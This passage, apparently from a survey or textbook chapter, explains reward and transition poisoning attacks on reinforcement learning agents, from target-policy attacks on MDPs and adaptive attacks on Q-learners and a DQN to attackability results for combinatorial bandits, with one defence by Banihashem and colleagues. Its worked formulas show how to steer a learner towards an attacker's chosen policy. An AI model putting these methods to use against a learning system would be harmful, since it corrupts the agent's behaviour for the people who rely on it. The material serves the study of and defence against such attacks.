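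The attacker needs to consider only the target's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 18 states and four actions, there are 54 of them. Checking these is enough because the difference in score between any policy and the target is a weighted sum of one-state effects. Each state's effect is what the agent gains or loses by deviating there once and then returning to the target, and its weight is how often the rival policy visits that state. The weights are never negative, so if every one-state deviation lowers the score, any combination of them does too. A lemma proves this and also shows that if the target beats every neighbour by at least ε, it beats every other policy by at least ε.

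The proof assumes that every policy visits every state. If the target policy never reached some state, changing its action there would not change its score, so it could not beat the resulting policy by any margin. Ma and colleagues avoid this assumption by imposing the margin on the Q-values in every state, but the attacker may then have to change rewards to correct behaviour in states the agent never visits.

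The attacker also may not need to specify a complete target policy. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), whoever changes the rewards specifies only which actions are acceptable in each state, accepts any policy that uses only those actions, and weighs the size of the change against the policy's performance under the original rewards. The mathematics is the same for an attacker and a well-intentioned designer.

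Rakhsha and colleagues also give a formula for the cheapest attack that leaves the target's own rewards alone. For each non-target action a in state s, the attacker subtracts

(neighbour's score − target's score + ε) / (share of time the neighbour spends in s),

or nothing if this is negative. The neighbour here is the policy that takes a in s and otherwise follows the target. The division is there because a cut to one reward lowers the neighbour's score only while the agent is in s, so a rarely visited state needs a larger cut.

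This restricted attack can be considerably larger than the unrestricted one, but it is the right choice against an agent that learns as it goes, because the attacker changes rewards only when the agent deviates from the target, as in the bandit attacks. Rakhsha and colleagues bound the expected number of deviations by a multiple of (regret + a constant)/ε, so choosing ε involves the same trade-off as choosing the margin m against UCB.

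The attacker needs to know the environment but not the learner's algorithm. Simulations with four states used UCRL, a no-regret algorithm for Markov decision processes, as the learner. The average change to the rewards per step fell towards zero under the restricted attack, while the total change under the unrestricted attack grew in proportion to time. The altered table stays fixed throughout both attacks. *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021) treats attacks that respond to the learner's progress, including live attacks on Q-learning, as an optimal control problem.

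### Changing the transitions

An attacker may find it easier to change which state follows an action than to change the action's reward. Rakhsha and colleagues mention inventory management, where market supply and demand determine the next state, and chatbots, whose state is the conversation history.

An attacker who can change only the transitions makes a rival action worse by redirecting it towards a bad state, but this does not always work. It fails when all rewards are equal, because every policy then has the same score whatever the transitions are. It also fails in the stay-or-leave example, where an agent that always leaves gets zero reward wherever its actions lead, while staying gives an immediate reward of 1. No change to the transitions can make leaving the better choice, although changing one reward easily can.

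Attacks on transitions are also harder to compute. Changing the transitions changes how much time each policy spends in each state, so the constraints multiply unknowns together and the program is no longer convex. In an environment with 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds to compute a reward attack and 157 seconds to compute an approximate transition attack. If the attacker leaves the transitions for the target policy's actions unchanged, the program becomes convex again and the time falls to 1.2 seconds. In their four-state environment, the reward attack worked for every margin they tried, up to 1, but the transition attack was impossible for margins above 0.85.

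In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the same paper, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) extend the results to discounted rewards and let the attacker combine both kinds of change. If the attacker moves a probability p from a good next state to the worst one, the action's Q-value falls by γp times the difference in value between the two states. This counts as a change of 2p, because one probability falls by p and another rises by p. Lowering the reward by 2p reduces the Q-value by 2p. If both kinds of change are weighted equally, altering the transition therefore takes a smaller change for the same reduction in Q-value when γ times the difference in value exceeds 2. With γ = 0.9, the values of the two states have to differ by more than 2.2.

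### An agent that reasons backwards from the attack

The agent in all these attacks assumes that the rewards it sees are the true ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops as soon as the target policy leads by exactly ε, so any neighbour of the target that trails by exactly ε is suspicious. Their agent knows the transitions and assumes that the attacker minimised the 2-norm of the change. It works out which true reward tables could have led to the one it sees, and picks the policy whose worst-case performance across those tables is best.

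After the 2-norm attack in the stay-or-leave example, the agent sees rewards of 0.396 for staying, 0.060 for leaving and 0.544 in the end state. A policy's score here is its discounted return times 1 − γ, so always staying scored 1 before the attack. In the altered table, leaving scores 0.496 and staying scores 0.396, so staying is now worse by exactly 0.1.

To describe the possible true rewards, Banihashem and colleagues use the occupancy measure, in this case the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. In the order stay, leave, end state, the shares are (1, 0, 0) for always staying and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for leaving at once. They prove that the true table is the observed one plus some non-negative multiple, k, of the difference between the two:

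(0.396, 0.060, 0.544) + k × (1, −0.1, −0.9).

At k = 0 nobody has tampered with the rewards, and k = 0.604 gives the actual rewards of (1, 0, 0). The agent cannot tell which k is right. If it leaves at once, its true score falls without limit as k grows. If it always stays, its worst score is 0.396, at k = 0. The policy with the best worst case mixes the two so that its score is the same for every k. It spends 45 percent of its discounted time on staying, which means staying with probability 0.89 at each step. Its true score is then 0.45, compared with 0 for the target and 1 for the best policy.

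The general method follows the same steps. The agent maximises its observed score over all occupancy measures, subject to the condition that no suspicious direction lowers its score. This is a linear program, because the permitted occupancy measures satisfy linear constraints. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy always scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the observed ones. The target policy has no such guarantee, and its true score can be arbitrarily low. (They assume, as Rakhsha and colleagues do, that every policy visits every state. The example breaks this assumption, but the calculation still works because the end state offers no choice of action.)

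They also compare the defended agent's loss with that of an agent that follows the target. Their result is strongest when actions do not influence the next state, as in a contextual bandit. The defence then roughly halves the loss, apart from terms that depend on ε and on how much observed score the agent gives up. In the bandit version of the example, the attacker changes the two rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.45 and 0.55. The defended agent picks each arm half the time, so it loses 0.5 per round instead of the 1 it would lose by following the target.

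When actions do influence the next state, this comparison holds only if changing the rewards in each suspicious direction raises the defended policy's score at least as much as the target policy's. Otherwise, the defended policy can score arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some possible true rewards, although the guarantee on the defended policy's own true score still holds.

The defence depends on the attacker's margin, which the agent does not know, so Banihashem and colleagues let the agent assume an upper limit on it. If the limit is at least as large as the margin, the agent finds the same policy as if it had known the margin. If the limit is too low, the defence has no effect, because the agent does not detect the attack and adopts the target policy. In the example, an agent with a limit of 0.1 has no protection against an attacker who uses a margin of 0.2, and the larger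 margin makes the attack only 9 percent bigger.

A very high limit avoids this but causes false alarms, because there is always a second-best action, and the agent will treat its reward as possibly altered even when nobody has changed it. If 0.396, 0.060 and 0.544 had been the true rewards, the defended agent would score 0.45 instead of the 0.496 it could have had, a small loss in this case. Choosing the limit is a game between attacker and defender, which Banihashem and colleagues leave unsolved.

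They tested the defence in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid. In the navigation task, the target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy scored 0.45. In the grid, the scores were −1.75 and −0.70. The defended agent scored significantly higher than the target policy in both, as long as its limit was at least the attacker's margin.

Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the suspicious actions no longer trailed by exactly the same amount and the agent missed some of them. Widening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.1 helped with the noise but could lower the score when there was none, because the agent then wrongly flagged other actions. An agent that estimates its rewards from a log, like the victim of Ma and colleagues, would also face noise in those estimates. The method also needs a table of all states and actions, and Banihashem and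 colleagues leave function approximation, such as neural networks, to future work.

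## Live attacks on a Q-learning agent whose estimates the attacker can see

The attacks on reward tables choose the altered rewards once and keep them. An attacker who can read the agent's Q-table during training can instead fit each change to the agent's current estimates. Zhang and colleagues work out how large the changes must be for a live attack to succeed, and how much time the attacker saves by adapting.

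The agent is a Q-learner that explores at random with probability ε. The attacker also knows the environment and the algorithm, and may change each reward by at most Δ (which here does not mean the gap between two arms). He may accept more than one action in a state. A target state is one where he accepts some of the available actions but not all.

An attack is feasible if, over an endless run, the expected number of rounds in which the Q-table does not favour the target is finite. The Q-table then favours the target in every round after some point.

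### How far the estimates can move

We can compare the real learner with two imaginary ones that start with the same Q-table and go through the same states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other the true reward minus Δ. In a Q-learning update, a higher reward or a higher old entry never lowers the result. The real learner's entries therefore stay between those of the two imaginary learners in every round, whatever the attacker does.

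The imaginary learners face fixed reward functions, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies to them. Adding Δ to every reward for ever raises each value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, the attacked table therefore satisfies

Q\*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Qₜ(s, a) ≤ Q\*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ),

where Q\* is the table the agent would learn without an attack. With γ = 0.9, no entry can end up more than 10Δ from its true value. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

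Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already proved this limit for fixed attacks, where the change to the reward depends only on the state and action. Q-learning still converges under such an attack, because the agent is in effect learning in an ordinary environment with different rewards. Zhang and colleagues extend the limit to adaptive attacks, even though the Q-table may never converge under them.

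### Thresholds for failure and success

Two entries in the Q-table can approach each other by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), because one can rise and the other fall by Δ/(1 − γ). If an action starts further behind than that, the attacker can never make it look best. This gives two thresholds:

Δ₁ = ½(1 − γ) × (the smallest lead of the best action over the second best, in any state)

Δ₂ = ½(1 − γ) × (the largest lead of the best action over the best acceptable action, in any target state).

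Below Δ₁, the agent eventually follows the truly best policy in every state, despite the attack. Below Δ₂, it eventually rejects the target in at least one state, but the attacker may still mislead it in others.

In the stay-or-leave example, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0, so Δ₂ is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This is exactly the amount needed, because a fixed attack succeeds by changing each of the three rewards by slightly more than 0.5.

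The threshold can also be far below the change an attack needs. Huang and Zhu use a reservoir with three water levels and a valve the agent can open or shut. Their agent minimises costs, which is equivalent to maximising rewards. The best policy opens the valve when the reservoir is full, and the attacker wants the agent to shut it so that the reservoir overflows. At the full level, the long-run costs of the two actions differ by 35.3, and the discount factor is 0.8. By the same formula, an attacker who changes each cost by less than 0.1 × 35.3 = 3.53 must fail. But the smallest fixed attack that works has to change some costs by about 17.7, five times as much.

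Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers can protect an agent by giving the best actions a large lead over the others. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen that lead and raise both thresholds tenfold, but it helps only if the attacker's cap does not grow with the rewards. A cap set by a range check would grow with them.

A third threshold, Δ₃, guarantees success. The attacker constructs a new Q-table by raising the entries for acceptable actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowering those for unacceptable actions by the same amount, in target states only. He then uses the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce this table. Each reward is the difference between an entry and γ times the expected best entry for the next state. If no entry moves by more than Δ/(1 + γ), no reward moves by more than (1 + γ) times that, which is Δ. The construction closes a lead of up to 2Δ/(1 + γ), so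 the attack works whenever Δ exceeds

Δ₃ = ½(1 + γ) × (the largest lead of an unacceptable action over the best acceptable one, in any target state).

For the stay-or-leave example, Δ₃ is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. At this value, the construction moves both entries to 5, and a slightly larger Δ makes the entry for leaving the higher one. Rewards of 5 for leaving and 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 for staying produce the tie. The largest change is 5, which is well within the cap of 9.5 but ten times the smallest change that a fixed attack needs.

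Δ₂ and Δ₃ have the same form as the limits Ma and colleagues found for attacks on stored data. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later recover Δ₃ from a more general test. Between Δ₂ and Δ₃, the formulas do not determine whether an attack can work. For fixed attacks, a convex program like Huang and Zhu's gives the exact threshold, but no similar calculation exists for adaptive attacks.

An attacker may not need access to every state. In another version of the reservoir example, Huang and Zhu's attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full and open at the two lower levels. He can do this by falsifying costs only at the full level, whatever the true costs are at the other levels. He sets the costs at the full level so high that the agent releases water at lower levels to avoid filling the reservoir, and he sets the cost of opening the valve at the full level higher than the cost of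 keeping it shut.

### Why a fixed attack is slow

A fixed attack with Δ above Δ₃ eventually succeeds, but the agent has to experience the altered rewards before it can learn from them. This can take a long time in the corridor that Zhang and colleagues use, which has four ordinary states and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts next to the goal. The target policy is to move right in every state except the leftmost, where the agent should walk into the wall.

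An agent that has learned to move right reaches the leftmost state only through random exploration. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it moves left with probability 0.05 in each round. Moving from the starting state to the next one takes 20 rounds on average. Getting one state further takes another 400, because the agent usually turns back and has to start again, and the last step takes 7,620, for a total of 8,040 rounds. Each additional state multiplies the time by about 19, so a corridor with one more state would take about 153,000 rounds.

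A smaller cap is nevertheless enough to reach the target in a longer corridor. The goal matters less from far away, so moving right from the leftmost state has a smaller lead over hitting the wall. For a corridor of 12 states, Δ₃ is about 0.063, less than half its value for five states. The attacker can use smaller changes but has to wait far longer for them to work.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the cost of their fixed attack is at most of order L⁵, where L is the covering time, the time the agent may need to try every action in every state. With ε-greedy exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove their claim that fixed attacks require exponential time. The evidence for that claim comes from the corridor, where the calculation assumes that the agent already prefers to move right. A fixed attack might work faster early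 in training if overly high initial estimates led the agent to try the unexplored states.

### Steering the agent one state at a time

An attacker who can see the Q-table can steer the agent to a target state instead of waiting for exploration to take it there. The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues first teaches the agent a route to that state, then teaches it the target action there. Both parts use the greedy attack, a step that changes which action the agent prefers in its current state.

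Suppose the agent is in the leftmost state of the corridor, where its estimates are 0.20 for left and 0.35 for right, and its learning rate is 0.9. It moves left into the wall. Without an attack, the entry for left would become

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.2135.

The attacker wants left to lead by 0.01, so the entry for left has to be 0.36. The update multiplies the reward by 0.9, so he adds (0.36 − 0.2135)/0.9, or about 0.163, to the reward. If the agent had moved right, he would have subtracted just enough to push right's entry below left's. When the update already leaves the entries in the desired order, he leaves the reward alone.

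An attacker has to change rewards much more when the agent learns slowly, because each reward has less influence on the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker would have to add about 1.6 to the reward to cause the same reversal.

Applying the greedy attack to the target policy from the start would not be enough. In the corridor, it would teach the agent to move right near the goal, and the agent would then rarely visit the leftmost state, or never if ε were 0. The Fast Adaptive Attack therefore works as follows.

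1. Rank the target states by how long the agent needs to reach them from the start, with the most distant first.
2. Work out the fastest route to the first state on the list. Use the greedy attack to teach the agent to follow this route, and to take the target action when it arrives.
3. Move on to the next target state and work out a route to it, without changing what the agent does in the target states it has already learned.
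4. When every target state has the right action, continue the greedy attack so that ordinary rewards do not undo the result.

In the corridor, the attacker first teaches the agent to move left in the three states nearest the goal, which leads it to the wall. He teaches it to stay there, then works back towards the goal, changing "left" to "right" in one state after another. The order matters because an agent that had already learned to move right in the second state from the wall could reach the wall only by exploring.

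Let k be the number of target states, |S| the number of all states, |A| the number of actions and H the maximum length of an episode. Zhang and colleagues prove that the cost of the attack is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + [|A|/(1 − ε)] × (|A|/ε)ᵏ × D,

where D is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent follows the fastest route but still explores at random. The first term covers the time spent teaching actions. The second covers travel to the target states, and it grows with k because a state whose action the attacker has already fixed may now send the agent the wrong way. In the worst case, the agent has to wait for a random action to get past it.

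In a grid where every move is reversible, D grows no faster than |S|². The whole bound is then polynomial in |S| if episodes are no longer than a constant multiple of |S| and k grows no faster than log |S|. The attacker can therefore have preferences in only a few states. The cap must also be large enough that it never limits a change the attack calls for. Zhang and colleagues call this level Δ₄ and have to find it by simulation because they have no formula for it.

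### Results in the corridor and the grid

Each move in the corridor gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. With γ = 0.9, the leftmost state is worth 0.385 to an agent that goes right, and 0.247 to one that bumps into the wall once before going right. The difference of 0.1385 determines the first three thresholds.

| Threshold | Value in the corridor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | 0.0069 | Below it, the agent learns the best policy |
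| Δ₂ | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker cannot enforce the whole target |
| Δ₃ | 0.132 | Above it, a fixed attack succeeds |
| Δ₄ | 1 | Above it, the bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack applies |

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds. With Δ = 0.2, their fixed attack took an average of 9,430 rounds, close to the 8,040 the agent needs to reach the wall by exploration. With Δ = 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack took only 30.4 rounds.

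The adaptive attack had a cap five times as large, which explains little of the difference, because the best fixed attacks found by a search improved only slightly as the cap rose to 1. But adaptive attacks depended heavily on a large cap, and at Δ = 0.1 they were no better than fixed ones. Both kinds still worked at that cap, which is below Δ₃. This is consistent with the theory, because Δ₃ is sufficient but not necessary.

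An attacker can search for better attacks by treating the attack itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The state includes the agent's Q-table, the action is the change to the reward, and the loss measures how far the Q-table is from favouring the target. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. When TD3 started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned corrections to it, the number of rounds the attack needed in the corridor fell from 30.4 to 13.

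That figure leaves out the attacker's preparation. TD3 trained for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 rounds each, so the attacker needs an accurate simulation of both the environment and the learner before the real attack begins. TD3 also needed a good starting point. When it started from scratch in two corridors and two versions of a grid, it never achieved all the target actions, probably because it failed to find the target states that the agent rarely visits.

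Zhang and colleagues tested corridors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with a cap of 2. The number of rounds needed grew roughly exponentially with corridor length for the best fixed attack they found, but linearly for the adaptive attacks. The theorem does not predict this linear growth, because its bound is exponential in k, and k grows with the corridor since the attacker has a preference in every state except the goal. For the five-state corridor, the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ alone is 20⁴ = 160,000, far more than the 30.4 rounds measured. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound can be improved.

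Another experiment used a 10 × 10 grid and two target policies, each tracing a path through part of the grid. In the first, the path begins at the target state farthest from the start. From there, the target actions lead the agent through the remaining target states, and TD3 barely improved on the Fast Adaptive Attack. In the second, the farthest state lies in the middle of the path. The Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 rounds and the TD3-refined version about 500, so teaching the farthest state first is not always fastest.

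All the experiments with Q-tables used a constant learning rate of 0.9. This helps the attacker, because one altered reward almost replaces the old estimate. The theorems assume a shrinking learning rate, so the experiments illustrate the thresholds but don't test them exactly.

A further experiment replaced the Q-table with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network. The agent had already learned to balance a pole on a cart, earning a reward of 1 for every round the pole stayed up, and the attacker wanted it to perform as badly as possible. Subtracting 1.1 from every reward leaves −0.1 per round, so dropping the pole early becomes the best policy. An adaptive attack found by TD3 ruined the agent's performance much faster than this constant subtraction. Zhang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's problem manageable, so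 the result does not show how well the method would work against a deep network whose layers are all being trained.

### When every route is slow

In some environments, adaptive attacks take more than polynomial time. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies a helpful teacher who controls only the rewards, which is mathematically the same problem as an attack with no cap. The paper constructs an environment where the agent must pass through a chain of D states to reach the states where it has something to learn. In each state of the chain, only one action can lead forward, and even that action may fail. Any mistake sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode.

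If each step forward succeeds with probability 0.45, the agent gets through a chain of ten states about once in 2,900 attempts. A teacher can use rewards to train the agent to choose the right action, but cannot prevent random exploration or change the transitions. The number of rounds needed therefore grows exponentially with D, even for the best possible teacher.

Their own method almost matches this lower bound. It needs at most on the order of

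|S||A|H × [1/(p(1 − ε))]ᴰ

rounds, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability, ε is now the probability of a non-greedy action, and D is the number of steps to the state that is hardest to reach. Like the Fast Adaptive Attack, the method teaches routes before target actions. It arranges the routes as a tree that starts at the initial state, and completes each branch from the far end backwards. A later route therefore never passes through a state whose action the teacher has already fixed, which removes the exponential dependence on the number of target states. Distance and unreliable transitions remain the obstacles.

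This bound is lowest when the agent does not explore at random, because exploration only takes it off the route. The bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack grows without limit as ε approaches 0, because its proof does not use the order in which the attack visits the target states and relies on exploration to get past those already taught. Finding the fastest attack for a particular environment is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The case where rewards must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, remains open.

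A one-state bandit has no counterpart to this steering. With γ = 0, Δ₂ and Δ₃ both equal half the best arm's lead over the target, so the range between them disappears. The learner can also pull any arm in any round, so the attacker never has to steer it to a particular state. The bandit attacks of Jun and colleagues also respond to the learner's running averages, but they adapt only the size of each change. In a Markov decision process, the attacker can also use the rewards to choose where the agent goes next, including states the agent would otherwise take thousands of rounds to find.

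## Episodic reinforcement learning with known transitions as a combinatorial bandit

In an episodic MDP, an agent that chooses a policy before each episode and then collects one return is much like a bandit learner pulling an arm in each round. If each policy is treated as an arm, attacks on ordinary bandits also apply here, and in principle they can make the agent follow a target policy with a total change to the rewards of order log T.

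The cost of those attacks is a sum over all the other arms, so the constant in front of log T grows with the number of arms. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, a policy picks one of two actions for each of 50 combinations of state and step, which makes 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 1.1 quadrillion. In a million episodes, a learner that treats these policies as unrelated arms cannot try each of them once. It receives only five million rewards in that time, so a bound on the attack cost that contains a factor of 2⁵⁰ is useless to the attacker. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that such an attack still counts as a success under the usual definition, which ignores constants.

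Two policies that take the same action in the same state collect the same reward there, so a learner that tries one also learns something about the other. Combinatorial bandits describe this overlap, and Balasubramanian and colleagues use them to decide which target policies an attacker can induce with little reward poisoning.

### Base arms and super arms

A driver who picks a route through a town is choosing a set of roads. Each road is a base arm with its own unknown average delay, and each route is a super arm. A town with 30 roads may have thousands of routes, but the driver has only 30 averages to learn. He has semi-bandit feedback if he notes the delay on every road he takes, but not if he records only the total delay when he arrives.

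A super arm may also trigger a base arm only some of the time. For example, the driver may take a side road only if the bridge is closed. Let p(i, S) be the probability that super arm S triggers base arm i. The reach of S is the set of base arms i for which p(i, S) > 0.

*Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Wang and Chen, 2017) describes CUCB, the standard learner for these problems, as follows.

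1. For each base arm, keep the number of observations N and their average.
2. In round t, add a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2N) to each average, and cap the result at 1.
3. Pass these optimistic estimates to an oracle, a routine that finds the best super arm for any given set of means.
4. Play that super arm, and update the average of every base arm it triggers.

CUCB keeps one average per base arm, regardless of which super arm triggered it. A delay on one road of a route therefore changes the estimate for every other route that uses that road.

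The analysis needs two conditions. Raising the mean of a base arm must never lower the value of a super arm. And if the means change from μ to μ′, the value of S may change by at most

c × Σ p(i, S) |μᵢ − μ′ᵢ|, summed over the base arms i,

for some constant c. The second condition ensures that a base arm which S rarely triggers has little influence on the value of S.

### Polynomial attackability and the gap

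The attacker sees which super arm the learner plays and the outcome of every base arm it triggers. He may change any of these outcomes to any value between 0 and 1, and the attack cost is the number of outcomes he changes. He knows the environment, including the mean rewards and the triggering probabilities, but not necessarily the learner's algorithm.

To rule out attacks that begin to work only after a quadrillion rounds, Balasubramanian and colleagues tighten the definition of "attackable". Let m be the number of base arms, K the largest number of base arms that any super arm can trigger, and p\* the smallest triggering probability above zero. A target is polynomially attackable if the following holds for every learner whose regret is at most a polynomial in m, K and 1/p\*, multiplied by T^(1−γ) for some γ > 0. With high probability, some attack

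- changes at most T^(1−γ′) outcomes, for some γ′ > 0, and
- makes the learner play the target in at least T − T^(1−γ′) rounds,

for every T above a threshold that is itself polynomial in m, K and 1/p\*.

A target is polynomially unattackable if there is a learner with the same kind of regret bound that, above a similar threshold, plays the target in at most half of the rounds under every attack of this size. This requires more than the absence of a successful attack, because an attack that got the target played in 60 percent of rounds would not satisfy the first definition but would still violate the second.

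A single number, the gap, decides between the two cases:

gap(S) = (true value of S) − (best value of any other super arm when every mean outside the reach of S is 0).

The first term is the target super arm's reward without an attack. The second is the highest reward any other super arm earns after the attacker lowers the rewards of all base arms outside the target as far as possible. If the attacker would accept any of several super arms, the gap is the largest of their individual gaps.

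In an ordinary bandit, each super arm is a single base arm. If the attacker sets the reward of every other arm to 0, the gap equals the target's mean reward. This gap is positive unless the target's reward is always 0, so ordinary bandits lack this kind of protection against attack. In a combinatorial bandit, another super arm may share base arms with the target, and the attacker cannot reduce their rewards for that super arm without also reducing them for the target.

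### Why the sign of the gap decides

In their main theorem, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a target is polynomially attackable if its gap is positive and polynomially unattackable if its gap is negative. The theorem does not cover a gap of exactly zero, where the result depends on how the learner breaks ties.

The attack for a positive gap has one rule. Whenever the learner triggers a base arm outside the target's reach, the attacker changes the outcome to 0. The learner then faces an ordinary combinatorial bandit in which the target is the best super arm by exactly the gap. If its regret is at most R(T), it plays other super arms in at most R(T)/gap rounds. Each of those rounds costs the attacker at most m changes, so the whole attack costs at most

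m × R(T) / gap.

The attacker changes no rewards in rounds when the learner plays the target, because the target triggers only base arms that the attack leaves alone. If R(T) is a polynomial P times T^(1−γ), the total poisoning falls below T^(1−γ/2) once T^(γ/2) exceeds P × m / gap. Against CUCB, the total is only a polynomial factor times log T.

The attacker uses the mean rewards only to check that the gap is positive. To carry out the attack, he needs only the list of base arms that the target can trigger. The attack may well be wasteful, since it sets the outcome of every base arm outside this list to 0 even where fewer changes would be enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not claim that the attack cost is optimal, and they have no lower bound to compare it with.

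For a negative gap, the proof needs one learner that resists the attack, and it uses CUCB. Suppose an attacker with a small budget got CUCB to play the target in most rounds. CUCB would then observe the target's own base arms repeatedly, and the budget would allow the attacker to falsify only a vanishing share of these observations. CUCB's averages for those base arms would therefore end up close to the truth. The attacker could still lower the apparent rewards of all base arms outside the target's reach, but never below 0. Because the gap is negative, some alternative would still have a higher reward than the target, and CUCB would switch to it.

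To make this precise, let g be the size of the negative gap, C the number of outcomes the attacker can change, and δ a small probability of failure. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that CUCB does not play the target once it has observed each of the target's base arms more than

N₀ = 6KcC/g + 18K²c² ln(4mT³/δ)/g²

times. The first term is large enough that C changes can move an average by at most g/(6Kc). The second term keeps the sampling error and the bonus below the same amount. A super arm can trigger at most K base arms, so each of these three errors shifts its value by at most g/6.

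CUCB therefore overestimates the target by at most g/2. It underestimates the rival by at most g/6, because the bonus offsets unlucky samples and leaves only the effect of the attacker's changes. The rival starts with a lead of g, so it keeps at least g − g/2 − g/6 = g/3.

We now bound how often CUCB can play the target before reaching that point. Each such play has probability at least p\* of triggering a base arm that still has fewer than N₀ observations. About 4N₀/p\* plays are enough to bring one base arm to N₀ observations, so CUCB plays the target at most 4mN₀/p\* times before that point. The budget C is at most T^(1−γ′), and N₀ grows no faster than T^(1−γ′) up to a logarithm, so the number of plays is below T/2 for large T. Because of the factor 1/p\*, T may have to be very large if the learner rarely triggers some of the base arms.

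### Spanning trees and shortest paths

Balasubramanian and colleagues apply the theorem to two problems on networks. In both, the learner minimises a cost between 0 and 1 on each edge, so the attacker raises costs to 1 instead of lowering rewards to 0. The gap is then the lowest cost of any rival after the attack minus the target's true cost.

A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the nodes of a network without forming a loop. In a triangle whose edges have weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, any two edges form a spanning tree. The attacker wants the learner to choose the tree with the highest total weight, 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The attacker raises the weight of the remaining edge from 0.2 to 1, which brings the other two trees to 1.5 and 1.9, so the target now has the lowest total by 0.1.

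This works on any network because all spanning trees have the same number of edges. Any other spanning tree replaces some of the target's edges with an equal number of others. Each replacement edge now has a cost of 1, and no target edge can have a cost above 1, so the gap of a spanning tree is never negative.

Paths between the same two nodes can differ in length, and this changes the result. Suppose the target path has three edges with a cost of 0.8 each, and a rival path has two edges. The attacker can raise the rival's total cost to at most 2, while the target's total is 2.4, so the gap is −0.4. If the target's edges cost 0.6 each, its total is 1.8 and the gap is +0.2.

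Balasubramanian and colleagues tested attacks on both problems using a network from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 directed edges. For spanning trees, one target was the tree with the second-lowest total edge weight, and another was the minimum spanning tree under random edge weights. Over about 3,000 rounds, the number of times the learner played the target grew linearly, while the attack cost grew sublinearly.

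For shortest paths, they compared 100 random targets with 100 targets built to be unattackable. The random targets gave the same pattern as the spanning trees. With the unattackable targets, the number of target plays stayed almost constant and the attack cost grew linearly. In one of these cases, the best path and the target share their first two edges. The target then takes three edges that together cost more than 2, while the best path takes two edges, which together can never cost more than 2.

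They found the unattackable targets by following a random walk until its cost exceeded the length of the shortest path by 0.5. "Length" presumably means the number of edges, since a target that costs only 0.5 more than the cheapest path could easily have a positive gap. They also tested only one attack, so only the theorem supports the claim that no other attack would do better.

The theorem also assumes that the oracle finds the best super arm. For many combinatorial problems this would take far too long, so learners use an approximate oracle and measure regret against a fraction of the best value. Balasubramanian and colleagues explain that the theorem cannot cover such learners in general, because a learner could play random super arms in a fixed share of rounds and still meet the weaker guarantee. No attacker could then keep that learner on the target almost all the time.

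In probabilistic maximum coverage, the learner chooses a fixed number of nodes to activate as many of their neighbours as possible. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that CUCB with a greedy, approximate oracle is attackable there whenever the gap is positive, and that the gap is never negative. On the Flickr network, the number of target plays began to rise linearly after about 5,000 of 100,000 rounds. In influence maximisation, where activated nodes go on to activate others, their similar attack never got the learner to play the whole target set, and they leave open whether a better attack exists.

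### From policies to super arms

Planning in an MDP with known transitions has an exact oracle, so the theorem applies to it in full. Balasubramanian and colleagues state the reduction as a corollary and prove it in an appendix. They assume finite sets of states and actions, a fixed starting state, and deterministic policies that may depend on the step. The learner knows the transition probabilities but not the mean reward μ(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

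For a policy π, let d_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. This is the occupancy measure, split by action. The value of the policy is the expected sum of its rewards:

V(π) = E[μ(s₁, a₁) + … + μ(s_H, a_H)]

= Σ_h Σ_(s,a) d_h(s, a) μ(s, a)

= Σ_(s,a) n(s, a) μ(s, a), where n(s, a) = d₁(s, a) + … + d_H(s, a).

The second line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The third groups the terms with the same state and action. The weight n(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent visits the pair in one episode. It depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the rewards, so a learner that knows the transitions can compute it in advance.

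The value of a policy is thus a weighted sum of unknown means with known weights, and the two problems match piece by piece:

| Combinatorial bandit | Episodic MDP |
|---|---|
| Base arm | A state and action, with an unknown mean reward |
| Super arm | A policy |
| Triggered base arms | The states and actions that occur in the episode |
| Semi-bandit feedback | A separate reward after every step |
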